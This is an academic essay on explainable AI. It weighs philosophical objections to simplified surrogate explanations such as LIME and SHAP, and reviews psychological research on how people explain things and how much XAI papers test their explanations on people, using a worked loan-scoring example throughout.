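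### Must a simpler copy be wrong?

Rudin objects to simplified copies even when experts use them. She argues that an explanation completely faithful to the black box would equal it, and nobody would need the original. So any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. A copy that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. If users cannot tell which cases those are, they cannot trust the copy, and Rudin thinks they cannot trust the black box either.

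Rudin's conclusion follows only for explanations that are supposed to cover every case. If a formula with three terms gave the network's score for every possible applicant, the lender could use the formula and delete the network. But an explanation can also cover a single case. "With debts of 6,000 euros, you would have scored 20" is exactly true of the network in our example, even though it leaves out nearly everything about the network and couldn't replace it.

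The 10% is also less of a worry because a user can run the black box to check whether the copy gives the right score for a particular applicant. But this check does not address Rudin's other objection, that a copy can match the outputs while using different inputs.

Rudin's example is software that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after release. Most such models use age and criminal record but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a copy could be fairly accurate using the rule that a person will be arrested because they are black. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use. ProPublica's model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond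 its correlations with age and criminal record. A defendant could therefore get a false and inflammatory explanation from a copy that matches the original's scores well.

### The reply from idealization

Scientists often misrepresent things on purpose in order to understand them, which philosophers call idealization. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses it to answer the critics. He breaks their objection down into premises:

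1. The copy computes something different from the black box.
2. The copy does not match the black box's outputs perfectly.
3. A copy with both defects probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because successful scientific models have the same defects. For example, the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. It treats the molecules as if they never interacted, so it is less accurate than the van der Waals equation, which accounts for their interactions. Students who learn the ideal gas law still understand gases better than they did before.

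His other example is a model further from reality. Vampire bats that have fed share blood with bats that have not, and biologists explain this with a repeated game in which returning favours benefits the bats in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction, which removes chance variation from inheritance and population size that would hide the effect of reciprocity.

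Fleisher finds the same benefits in LIME. Its formula is much simpler than a neural network, it marks minor inputs as unimportant by setting their weights to zero, and it focuses on the patterns that interest the user. In one case, LIME showed that a program was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A developer could learn this without a faithful account of everything the network did.

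The analogy is weaker for the loan. Fleisher defends LIME's focus on small changes by arguing that applicants are more likely to make them. But our applicant had to reduce their debts by 4,000 euros, and the weight was correct only for the first thousand. Physicists know much more about the limits of the gas law. Sullivan (2024) explains in *SIDEs* that they can derive a more accurate equation and show that its extra terms become vanishingly small under suitable conditions. Nobody has a comparable derivation for the formula on the officer's screen.

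Fleisher concedes that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features mattered most, and that successful uses may be rare now. He claims only that no objection in principle rules out successful uses. That seems right, but it leaves open how a lender could tell a good idealization from a mistake.

Sullivan takes up that problem by contrasting the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution from the Dutch health institute RIVM. To reduce computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the assumption was later dropped. On the theory Sullivan applies, a model may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome it is meant to explain.

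She turns this into possible tests, in which b(x) is the black box's output for an input x and e(x) is the copy's:

- *Map:* b(x) = e(x) for every x.
- *Elimination:* if one removes any of the inputs that the copy treats as irrelevant, the black box still makes the same decision.
- *Prob:* a weaker version of either test, which requires only that it hold with a probability above some threshold.

LIME and SHAP fail the first test. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method approached 85% agreement with the black box and LIME often did worse. A probabilistic standard might be enough for a developer looking for bugs, but she doubts it suits people who want the actual reason for a decision.

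The second test would catch Rudin's false rule, because a copy that mentions only race treats age and criminal record as irrelevant, and removing them would probably change the original prediction. Sullivan knows of no experiment that applies this test. She suspects that LIME and SHAP would not pass it reliably, since researchers have made both hide the most important feature. The problem with salaries also applies to this test, because the result may depend on what replaces the removed input.

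### Good for whom, and for what?

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, starts from the same comparison with scientific models as Mittelstadt and colleagues but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks that true explanations of black boxes are out of reach and that the field should aim for understanding, which can include some falsehood. A subway map distorts distances and the routes of the tunnels, but passengers can rely on it because it shows the right lines, stations and intersections. Similarly, a copy of a black box is appropriate if it fits the original well enough, comes with information about its limits, and makes sense to its audience.

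Páez goes too far in treating truth as unattainable, as the statement about debts of 6,000 euros shows. But he would not be satisfied with a handful of such facts. He argues that someone who changes inputs and watches the outputs can form only weak generalisations, and that understanding one decision requires some grasp of how the model works as a whole.

Nyrup and Robinson (2022) develop a similar view for medical AI in *Explanatory pragmatism*. They want a framework that accommodates researchers' growing recognition that explainability depends on context, audience and purpose, and is not a single property that can be measured and optimised. A 2026 revision, announced in Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026), describes explanation as a goal-directed activity in a particular situation.

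Explanatory pragmatism accounts for why a formula can help a developer but fail an applicant. But false statements can be useful too. Suppose a lender tells all refused applicants that their debts were too high, to keep them calm. They understand the message, and some repay their debts and are better off. If the network ignored debts, the lender still hasn't explained the refusals, so explanatory pragmatism needs a further condition.

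Páez's requirement that the copy fit the black box would exclude this case, although he leaves open how close the fit must be. Fleisher adds a stricter rule for people who are owed a justification. A lender who tells an applicant that their income was too low must be right that income drove the decision. Sullivan's condition is the most helpful, because the audience and purpose determine which question is asked, but not its correct answer. If the applicant asks whether repaying 500 euros would raise their score, the weight of 0.8 gives the right answer. If they ask how much they must repay to be approved, the same weight gives an amount that is 1,500 euros off.

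Truth is not sufficient either, because a true explanation can hide a difference that mattered. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* describes a lender who tells a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan. The lender deliberately doesn't mention that being a man would have been enough. Sullivan makes the same point about counterfactual explanations in general. Their defenders say they cannot be false, since they come from the black box itself, but someone still has to choose which ones to present.

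### Assumptions built into the methods

Developers of explanation methods also have to decide what counts as a good explanation, and they often leave that decision unstated. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines the assumptions in the original papers on well-known methods about whether a correct explanation exists independently of what people think, and how people would recognise one.

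Some methods work backwards through a network's layers to produce a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced the output. Though closely related, they differ in what they count as an explanation. The simplest computes how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and treats that as a fact about the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation defines an explanation as a set of contributions that add up to roughly the output, and its paper defends the results mostly by showing that the maps look good. Integrated Gradients explains an image only by comparison with a reference image.

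Judging maps by their looks is risky, because a map may look right just because it highlights what a person would have looked at. Mattioli and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose methods whose assumptions fit their field. Medical research, for example, assumes a reality outside the human mind, so it should avoid methods that judge an explanation by human expectations.

Their labels for the four sets of assumptions, which range from "logical positivist" to "postmodernist", sometimes exaggerate the differences. For example, they class Integrated Gradients as postmodern because it needs a reference point. But the contributions of −8 and −4 in our short formula are plain facts about the formula, even though they also need reference points.

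### Looking inside the network

Researchers could avoid Rudin's problem of copies that use the wrong inputs by looking for causes among the network's own components, as they do in mechanistic interpretability. On the account of causation that Fleisher adopts, X causes Y if changing X, without changing anything else that affects Y, reliably changes Y. This is easier to test on a network than on a colony of bats. If researchers suspect that a group of neurons responds to late payments, they can switch it off, run the same applicants again and see whether late payers score higher.

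Afroogh and colleagues note that a detailed account of a model's internal logic may itself be complex. Making it readable requires picking out a few components and treating the rest as if they did nothing. This is another idealization and needs the same tests. Fleisher also doubts that the workings of individual units would interest most people affected by a decision, who want to know which facts about them counted and what they could change. Mechanistic interpretability may therefore provide better evidence for a simplified explanation, but applicants would still need that explanation.

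Even a perfect account of the network would not tell applicants whether they are a bad risk. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* distinguishes why a system refused someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* addresses the step from explaining a model to explaining the world. According to Jensen's *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026), Sullivan holds that a model shows only how something could come about until scientists have reduced their uncertainty about the model's link to the real phenomenon. A lender might know exactly how the network uses postcodes but have no evidence that living in a particular place makes anyone default.

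### Is post-hoc explanation paradoxical?

Afroogh and colleagues go further than Rudin and argue that explaining black boxes to users is self-defeating, though they accept that the tools help developers with debugging. Their first paradox is that deep explanations are faithful but too hard to understand, while superficial ones are understandable but unfaithful. This tension is real, but it has exceptions, such as the subtotals of the long formula and well-chosen counterfactuals, which are both short and exact.

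Afroogh and colleagues' second paradox concerns a black box M₁ and its copy M₂. If M₂ is complete and faithful, nobody needs both models, as Rudin had argued. If M₂ is incomplete or unfaithful, its relation to M₁ is opaque, so someone needs a third model, M₃, to explain it. If M₃ is complete, the whole arrangement is unnecessary. If it isn't, someone needs M₄, and so on without end. Afroogh and colleagues compare this to Russell's paradox, the contradiction that arises from the set of all sets that are not members of themselves.

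The work on idealization suggests the reply that an imperfect copy needs evidence about where it holds, but that this evidence doesn't have to be another model. Physicists can find out where the gas law fails by measuring gases. Our lender could have found the formula's fault by running the network once, without M₃.

The argument also requires a complete copy to represent the black box's workings in "sufficient detail", but leaves open what the detail must be sufficient for. A copy can be detailed enough to answer an applicant's question but far too crude to replace the network. A perfect copy doesn't create a contradiction either. A lender who discovered that a short formula matched the network everywhere would have learned something valuable and could switch to the formula.

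The problem is harder to dismiss in a practical case described by Afroogh and colleagues, in which a language model assigned scanning protocols to neuroradiology patients. Heat maps marked the words that supposedly most influenced the model's output. Deleting those words made the model perform much worse, which suggested that the maps were accurate. But experts found that the maps often missed the clinically decisive words. The model may have relied on the wrong words, the maps may have misrepresented the model, or the deletion test may have been too crude to distinguish between these possibilities.

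## Psychological studies of how people explain things to one another

Like the lender with its short formula, anyone who explains something has to choose what to mention. Psychologists have studied how people explain things since at least the 1940s, often by giving students a short story and asking why something happened. From his survey of this research, Miller drew four findings that he thought most people working in AI did not know:

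- Explanations are contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another.
- Explanations are selected. People cite one or two causes out of many, and certain biases affect which ones.
- Causes explain better than probabilities. A statistic does not satisfy people unless a cause comes with it, and they do not always prefer the likeliest explanation.
- Explanations are social. People give them in conversation and fit them to what they think the listener believes.

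The evidence is better for some of these than for others, and several of the best-known experiments tested something slightly different.

### Finding causes and giving explanations

"Explanation" can mean a thought process, the product of that process, or an exchange between people. When a loan officer wonders why an applicant scored so low, the thought process is finding the causes and picking out the ones that matter. The product is a statement such as "your debts are too high". The exchange begins when the officer tells the applicant, who may ask which debts.

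Psychologists use the word "attribution" for finding the causes of an event. Miller argues that much of explainable AI stops at attribution. In his view, showing someone a chain of causes is not yet explaining, even if that person could work out an explanation from it. For the formula with 5,000 terms, a feature attribution would list all the causes correctly, but the applicant would still have to find the important ones.

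People usually have to infer causes from what they have seen, whereas Miller assumes that a system explaining its own decision can identify the causes with certainty. This assumption holds for the short formula but not for a neural network with LIME attached. LIME only estimates what matters, more like a person guessing why a colleague did something.

### Fact and foil

The philosopher Peter Lipton used "fact" for the event that happened and "foil" for the alternative the questioner has in mind. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean "rather than leave it shut", "rather than open the window" or "rather than let Michael open it". "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut. It doesn't help someone who wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot was a reason to do that too.

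Peter Lipton's rule is that an answer should cite something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Suppose our applicant asks, "Why was I refused when she was approved?" The other applicant has debts of 5 and is otherwise identical, so her score is 20 + 6 − 4 = 22. The terms for income and years in the job are the same for both applicants, so the gap of 0.8 × (10 − 5) = 4 points comes entirely from debts. The lender can give a complete answer without mentioning income, even though income contributes the most to both scores.

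If our applicant instead asks about someone with an income of 50 and the same job and debts, who scored 23, the answer is income. The refusal is the same in both cases, so no single explanation of it can be right for every questioner. The lender could also hand over both applicants' full attributions, but then our applicant would have to subtract one list from the other. Miller criticises AI researchers for this, saying that many systems accept contrastive questions but answer them with two complete explanations instead of the difference.

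A foil is easy to confuse with a counterfactual. A foil is a different outcome, such as approval, while a counterfactual removes or changes a cause, as in "if your debts had been 7.5".

Miller takes a classification of contrastive questions from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who distinguish three kinds:

- A P-contrast compares two properties that one object could have. "Why did you refuse my application rather than send it to an officer for review?" The answer depends on the lender's rule for reviews, which is not in the formula at all.
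- An O-contrast compares two objects, such as our applicant and the one with smaller debts.
- A T-contrast compares one object at two times. "Why did you refuse me this year when you approved me last year?" If our applicant then had 2 years in the job, debts of 5 and the same income, the score was 20 + 4 − 4 = 20, which was just enough.

In the T-contrast, two things have changed since last year. The applicant's extra debts took away 4 points, and the extra year in the job added 2. Because the extra year helped the applicant, it cannot explain the refusal, but a program that merely listed differences would wrongly include it as a reason.

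Contrasts work badly when the two cases have little in common. Peter Lipton observed that a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. A loan applicant will not learn much by asking why the lender approved a millionaire with a mortgage on three hotels.

Much of the support for the contrastive view comes from philosophers' examples like these, but psychologists have also tested it. Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some people to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a particular category. Those who described the robots mentioned significantly more features, while those who explained concentrated on features that distinguish one category from another. A lender's software also sorts things into categories, so the result is relevant here, although it does not show that every why-question has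 a foil.

### Which causes people pick

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, studied how people imagine that an event could have turned out differently. They told students about a Mr. Jones, who braked for an amber light although he could easily have driven through. When he set off again, a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car and killed him. In one version of the story, Jones had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view. In the other, he took his usual route but had left work early. About 60 students read each version and completed an "If only" sentence as Jones's family might have. The table gives the number of first answers of each kind.

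| What the answer changed | Unusual route | Early departure |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 33 | 8 |
| The time of departure | 2 | 16 |
| Stopping at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The teenager's presence | 13 | 18 |
| Something else | 3 | 1 |

Students tended to change unusual details back to what was normal. Nobody wrote that Jones could have reached the crossing two or three seconds earlier, although that would also have saved him. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people prefer changes that remove something surprising, and rarely replace one arbitrary value with another.

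How people imagine events going differently also depends on whose side they take. In another version with more detail about the teenager, 68% of the students who answered on behalf of his relatives imagined him away from the scene, most often by keeping the car keys out of his reach. Only 28% of those who answered for Jones's relatives mentioned the teenager.

Miller describes the task as identifying primary causes, but the students were completing a sentence that began "If only". Kahneman and Tversky remarked on how few answers changed the teenager's driving, which people would naturally call the cause. People may wish something had been different without thinking it explains what happened. The unusual event also had a limited effect. In the version where Jones left early, more students changed his stop at the light than his departure time.

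People still have to select which causes to include in an explanation, whatever guides their choice. The psychologist Denis Hilton diagrammed the causes in a story only a few paragraphs long and found more than 20 events and 30 causes.

Later experiments found that people also focus on chosen actions, especially inappropriate ones. In a story used by Girotto and colleagues, four things delayed a Mr. Bianchi, who came home late and found his wife unconscious. When people imagined how things could have gone differently, they overwhelmingly changed the only delay he had chosen, a stop at a bar. When McCloy and Byrne gave a similar character several chosen delays, people were more likely to name the inappropriate ones, such as stopping for a burger, as causes.

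Samland and Waldmann asked participants about a department where assistants may take pens from the cupboard but professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take a pen, and none are left. Participants rated the professor as a cause more than three times as strongly as the assistant, although both had done the same thing. Hilton interprets people in such studies as taking "cause" to mean "responsible".

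If a refusal letter shows that a missed payment and a low income each took 4 points off an applicant's score, readers may well treat the missed payment as the cause, because only the missed payment breaks a rule.

### Abnormal conditions and comparison groups

The first accounts of how people choose a cause compared people with scientists. In 1967 the psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people look for the factor that is present when the effect occurs and absent when it does not. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) illustrates this with John, who laughed at a comedian. If nobody else laughed, the cause is something about John. If John laughs at no other comedian, it is something about this comedian. If John has never laughed at this comedian before, it is something about the occasion.

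In *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, Hilton and Slugoski (1986) wrote that people's explanations deviated systematically from what earlier theories predicted. They proposed that people instead look for an abnormal condition, and reported two experiments supporting this. Their example was the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which required both oxygen in the atmosphere and a faulty seal. People cite the seal because oxygen is present at every launch and a faulty seal is not.

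Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, advise AI researchers to leave Kelley's theory behind in favour of newer ones like this. That seems too quick, because Cheng and Novick (1991) developed a version of it that also deals with the oxygen. In their model, people estimate how much more often the effect occurs with a factor than without it:

contrast = P(effect | factor) − P(effect | no factor)

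People compare cases only within a set that the context picks out. Oxygen is present at every shuttle launch, so people comparing launches treat it as a background condition. If the set included experiments in airless chambers, oxygen could count as a cause.

The two theories give the same account of the shuttle but differ on how people think. The practical lesson for a lender is much the same under both, because someone has to decide which applicants to compare this one with. A program with thousands of loan records can also calculate the contrast in this formula.

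The way researchers ask questions affects what they find. Hilton compares four studies of Kelley's theory. In two of them, the answer sheet listed combinations of causes, such as John together with this particular comedian, and people gave combinations in 61% and 48% of their answers. In the other two, the sheet did not list all the combinations, and people gave them in 35% and 37% of their answers. People may cite single causes partly because those are the options they are given.

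### Causes, probability and simplicity

When Miller concludes that "probabilities probably don't matter", he means partly that a statistic makes a poor explanation. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. Explaining why most students did badly would be better, and pointing out the mistakes in her own paper would be better still. This claim is convincing, but it rests mainly on examples.

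The other claim is that people judge explanations by more than how likely they are to be true. In an experiment, Read and Marcus-Newhall described a woman who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising and had mononucleosis and a stomach virus. They may have liked the simplicity of a single cause, or they may just have thought that three separate problems at once were unlikely.

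Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, set out to separate the effects of simplicity and probability on which explanations people prefer. Her participants played doctors on the planet Zorg and treated an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one each. When she gave no information about how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the more satisfying explanation.

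She then gave 144 students the frequencies, using eight different sets of numbers with 18 students for each. In the most extreme set, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had the single disease, 610 had the second disease and 620 had the third. If the diseases occur independently, about 610 × 620 / 750 = 504 aliens have both common diseases. The pair was therefore about ten times as likely as the single disease, but 39% of the students still chose the single disease.

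Most of the others did take the frequencies into account. Fewer students chose the single disease as the pair became more likely, and about half of all students gave probability as their reason, whichever explanation they chose. Lombrozo calculated that the group weighed the frequencies about correctly but initially treated the simpler explanation as roughly four times as likely. Miller's summary is therefore too strong, because probabilities affected the students' choices, although it took a lot of evidence to overcome their preference for one cause.

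Students preferred the single disease partly because they had trouble with the arithmetic. When the odds were 2 to 3 against the single disease, 61% chose it. Lombrozo gave another group the same frequencies and also told them how many aliens had each pair of diseases, including the 73 with the relevant pair. Only 17% of this group chose the single disease. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one made much less difference, and 46% still chose the single disease.

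A simple explanation can also distort what people remember. In another of Lombrozo's experiments, students saw pictures of aliens with and without each disease, so they had to judge the frequencies for themselves. About 7% of the aliens had the single disease. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single one, students who chose the single disease as the explanation later estimated that 19% of aliens had it, while those who chose the pair estimated 8%. Lombrozo thinks the choice of explanation probably came first and raised the estimate.

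Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) point out in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* that simpler explanations often fit the data less well, so preferring them is not always sensible. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) consider the possibility that people use simplicity as a clue to probabilities they are unsure of, which would be consistent with the effect of supplying the missing probability.

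How to count causes is also debatable. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* distinguishes the total number of causes in an explanation from the number of root causes, which the explanation leaves unexplained. If an applicant's job loss led to new debts and late payments, the explanation has three causes but only one root cause, the job loss. A feature attribution would list the debts and late payments separately and might omit the job loss.

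### Explanation as conversation

Hilton emphasises that "explain" is a verb with three places, because someone explains something to someone. He therefore expects explainers to follow the rules of cooperative conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice set out in 1975. Grice grouped them under four headings, and a lender could break any of them:

- Quality means saying only what you believe and have evidence for. A lender breaks this rule by using LIME's weight for debts to give advice about amounts that LIME never tried.
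- Quantity means saying as much as the listener needs and no more. A printout of 5,000 terms is too much.
- Relation means being relevant. Income is beside the point if the question is about an applicant who has the same income.
- Manner means being clear, brief and orderly. MYCIN's original display of its rules in LISP would fail here for most physicians.

People adapt their explanations to the listener. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. A researcher posing as another participant then asked why George had done it. Some participants believed the questioner already knew about George's character, while others believed the questioner knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to cite what they thought the questioner did not know.

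In a second experiment, described in *Attribution in Conversational Context*, speakers changed their explanation of the same event when they turned to a questioner with different knowledge. People who habitually adjust their behaviour to their company changed their explanations no more than others did, and if anything less.

Listeners rely on these rules too, so irrelevant details can mislead them. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the description also included facts that had nothing to do with grades, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. In a follow-up study, Tetlock and colleagues told participants that someone had picked the facts at random, and the effect disappeared. Apparently, people normally assume that whoever mentions a fact has a reason to. If a lender mentions in a refusal letter that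 it has verified the applicant's address, the applicant might conclude that the address counted against them.

Conversation also lets the explainer check whether the listener has understood, but asking "is that clear?" is a poor way to do it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) had people rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then write out step by step how these work. People lowered their ratings after trying. Rozenblit and Keil called their initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

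Miller describes a better test, recommended by the philosophers Michael Scriven and Douglas Walton, in which the explainer asks a new question, as in an exam. The lender could ask our applicant whether repaying 2,000 euros would be enough. Someone who has understood the formula will say no, because the score would rise by only 1.6 points, to 19.6. An applicant who found the letter clear but didn't understand the formula may not be able to tell.

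### Reasons, beliefs and intentions

People explain actions differently from other events, and they readily see actions where there are none. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked 34 students simply to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others described living beings, usually people, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fought over a woman.

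Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 students to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle with words like "aggressive", "bad-tempered" or "bully". They also played the film backwards to a third group of 44. Nearly all of these students still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. The movements themselves evidently guided the interpretation.

The psychologist Bertram Malle developed the most complete account of how people explain behaviour, in Miller's judgement. For unintentional behaviour, people just give causes, such as "she pressed the wrong key because she was tired". For intentional behaviour, Malle distinguishes three kinds of explanation, which a refusal by a human loan officer can illustrate:

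- A reason gives the beliefs and desires on which the person acted. "She thought he couldn't repay, and she wanted to avoid a loss."
- A causal history gives the background to those reasons, such as personality or culture. "She trained at a very cautious bank."
- An enabling factor gives what made it possible for the action to succeed. "Her manager lets her decide loans of this size."

Giving the officer's reasons presents her as rational, while giving a causal history can make her seem less in control. Small changes of wording also matter. According to Malle and colleagues, a speaker who says "she went back because the key is in the house" suggests that the speaker also believes the key is there, whereas "because she thinks the key is in the house" leaves this open. Similarly, a lender who writes "your debts are too high" endorses the judgement, while one who writes "the system rated your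 debts as too high" keeps some distance from it.

### The argument for using this research in AI

Miller's case for applying all this to AI, which he also made with his colleagues Howe and Sonenberg, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Explanations of AI systems are for people.
2. People understand and judge explanations in regular ways, which researchers have described.
3. Designers' own intuitions are a poor guide to what other people will understand.
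4. So designers should build on this research, and should test their explanations on people.

Miller and colleagues support the premise about designers with an analogy from software. Alan Cooper argued that programs are often hard to use because programmers design them for themselves. Similarly, someone who has spent months on a neural network may find a list of weights natural.

Designers can correct their intuitions without reading any psychology. Miller and colleagues praise the inventors of LIME, who cited no social science of this kind and ran their own experiments to work out what people needed. But they argue that many researchers will not be able to do this, and that existing research is a sound place for those researchers to start.

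Mueller and colleagues' caution about student samples applies to the regularities psychologists have found. All of Heider and Simmel's participants were undergraduate women, and Lombrozo recruited hers from an elite university. The results also depend on presentation, as the drop from 61% to 17% in Lombrozo's study shows. The research is therefore better suited to suggesting designs than to showing that they work. A designer can learn from it that applicants will probably compare themselves with somebody they know, build a tool that answers questions about such comparisons, and then test whether applicants understand the answers.

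### Objections to the transfer

Much of this research concerns human behaviour, so it may not apply to a credit formula. De Graaf and Malle answer that people assign human traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the same terms. Miller agrees, and thinks Heider and Simmel's film shows "unequivocally" that people attribute beliefs and desires to artificial objects. The film is weaker evidence for decision systems than that suggests, because its shapes chased and hit each other, which a number on a loan officer's screen does not do.

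The objection applies most strongly to Malle's account of reasons. That account fits a robot that plans its route towards a goal much better than it fits a formula that computes a weighted sum, and it would be false to say that the formula "wanted" to protect the bank. The objection applies less to the research on contrast and selection, because many of those studies were about diseases, explosions or categories of objects.

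Reasons also matter for decision systems because people chose to use the formula. In an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman approves a profitable programme and says that he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of participants said that the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, 23% said that he had helped intentionally. Applicants may likewise judge that a lender intentionally disadvantages a group if it knows that its software does so and doesn't act, and an explanation of the formula would not answer that complaint.

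Developers and regulators may need something other than everyday explanations. Miller largely concedes this by limiting his survey to explanations of particular events, mainly for ordinary users. A developer looking for a bug may need the causes that a considerate explainer would leave out, and a regulator needs to know about all applicants, not just the difference between two.

Vasilyeva and colleagues gave people different tasks, such as finding the causes of an organism's traits or sorting organisms into groups, and found that participants preferred the kind of explanation that suited their task. These findings are a reason to find out what a regulator is trying to do, and they give no reason to assume that a regulator needs the same explanation as an applicant.

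Van Bouwel and Weber raise a different objection, that not every why-question has a foil. Someone may just be curious how a fact came about, and then a good answer traces an unbroken chain of causes. Miller reports this view but still writes that people request only contrastive explanations. The evidence does not support "only", and an applicant preparing to contest a refusal may reasonably want the whole calculation.

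A questioner may have a foil in mind, meaning an alternative to what happened, without mentioning it. If someone asks "Why did you refuse me?", Miller suggests comparing that person with a normal case. Reading the question as "Why did you refuse me rather than not refuse me?" does not help, because answering it amounts to giving all the causes of the refusal, as Peter Lipton showed.

Suppose the lender's typical successful applicant has an income of 45, 6 years in the job and debts of 8, which gives a score of 22.5 + 12 − 6.4 = 28.1. Our applicant is 10.1 points behind, and 6 of those points come from years in the job. The lender would explain the refusal mainly by the short time in the job. But this answer would baffle our applicant if they were thinking of the woman with debts of 5, who had been in her job for just as long. It is safer to ask people whom or what they are comparing themselves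 with, or to let them choose the comparison.

The most serious objection is that a system should not cater to a bias just because people have it. Miller invites this objection when he suggests that, if the goal is trust, designers might rank simplicity and agreement with people's existing beliefs above likelihood. He allows that a less likely explanation may sometimes be better if it is more convincing. That advice would undermine DARPA's aim of appropriate trust, and it breaks Grice's maxim of quality.

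One can reject that advice and still accept most of the research. When someone asks about the woman with smaller debts and the lender mentions only debts, it leaves out causes that are irrelevant to the question, without misleading anyone. The lender would mislead if it blamed a missed payment, because people find rule-breaking a more natural cause, and left out a low income that took off just as many points. Miller himself says elsewhere that truth is necessary for a good explanation, though not sufficient.

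Designers can also use studies of bias to counteract it. Students in Lombrozo's study had the frequencies they needed and mostly knew how to combine them, but many chose the less likely explanation until she did the calculation for them. A lender that expects applicants to focus on a single cause can list the points for the other causes beside it.

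## Reviews of the literature: how far the field uses social science or tests on people

Miller's case for drawing on psychology depends partly on his claim that most other researchers rely on their own sense of what makes a good explanation. One can check this by counting how many papers cite research on human explanation and how many test their explanations on people. Several groups have done so, and their figures for tests on people range from under 1% of papers to more than 20%.

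### "Inmates running the asylum"

In the title of their 2017 paper, Miller and colleagues warn of "inmates running the asylum", Cooper's phrase for programmers designing software for themselves. They criticise their own field for the same thing, writing that "most of us as AI researchers are building explanatory agents for ourselves".

To support the charge, Miller and colleagues scanned the reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. The organisers had asked researchers to send in related papers, so the list shows what the community considered relevant. Miller and colleagues had not contributed to it. They excluded a psychologist's survey of research on explanation and five papers they judged off topic, which left 17 of the 23 entries.

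They scored each paper on two points. The first was whether it cited research, based on behavioural experiments, on how people explain things, with a higher score if it also derived a method from that research. Of the 17 papers, 11 cited none, 4 cited some and 1 derived a method from it. They could not score the remaining paper because they could not find one of its references. The second point was whether the paper's own evaluation used data from studies of human behaviour. This did not apply to three papers that had no method to evaluate. Four of the other 14 had evaluated with people.

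Only one paper received the top score, for having "built on" social science. It was a survey, although that score was supposed to require an algorithm for generating explanations. Four of the scored papers reported tests on people and five cited social science, but none did both.

For this list, the charge of ignoring social science is well supported, but the charge about testing is weaker. Miller and colleagues write that "serious human behavioural experiments are not currently being undertaken", yet 4 of the 14 papers (29%) did include tests on people. They do call their scan "light" and only illustrative.

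Two later papers make the results sound worse than they were. A footnote in *Explaining Explanations in AI* reports that none of the papers on the list used social science on explanation, but five of the 17 cited some. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report that none of the 23 included any empirical testing, but four of the on-topic papers and one of the off-topic papers did. Suh, Hurley and colleagues also describe the 23 as papers published at the workshop, although the reading list went back to 1991.

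### Larger counts

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, read 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. Of all the papers, 58% measured the quality of their explanations in some way and 22% reported a user study. Fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the relevant domain, which is about 5% of all the papers. Measurement became slightly more common over the years, while the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%.

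A measurement can also rest on intuition. Nauta and colleagues list twelve qualities an explanation might have, and most of the papers that measured anything covered only one or two. One of the most common was coherence, or agreement with what people already know or believe. For example, researchers might compare a heat map with the parts of an image that a person would have marked. This comparison has the same weakness as judging maps by their looks.

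Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which 36 (31%) ran user studies. Many of these studies tested whether counterfactuals help people at all, not a particular method of generating them. The review covered 100 methods. Researchers had tested at most a quarter of them on people, and only 7 papers compared one method with another. A lender that wanted to tell applicants how far to reduce their debts would therefore have many methods to choose from but very little evidence about which one its applicants would find most helpful.

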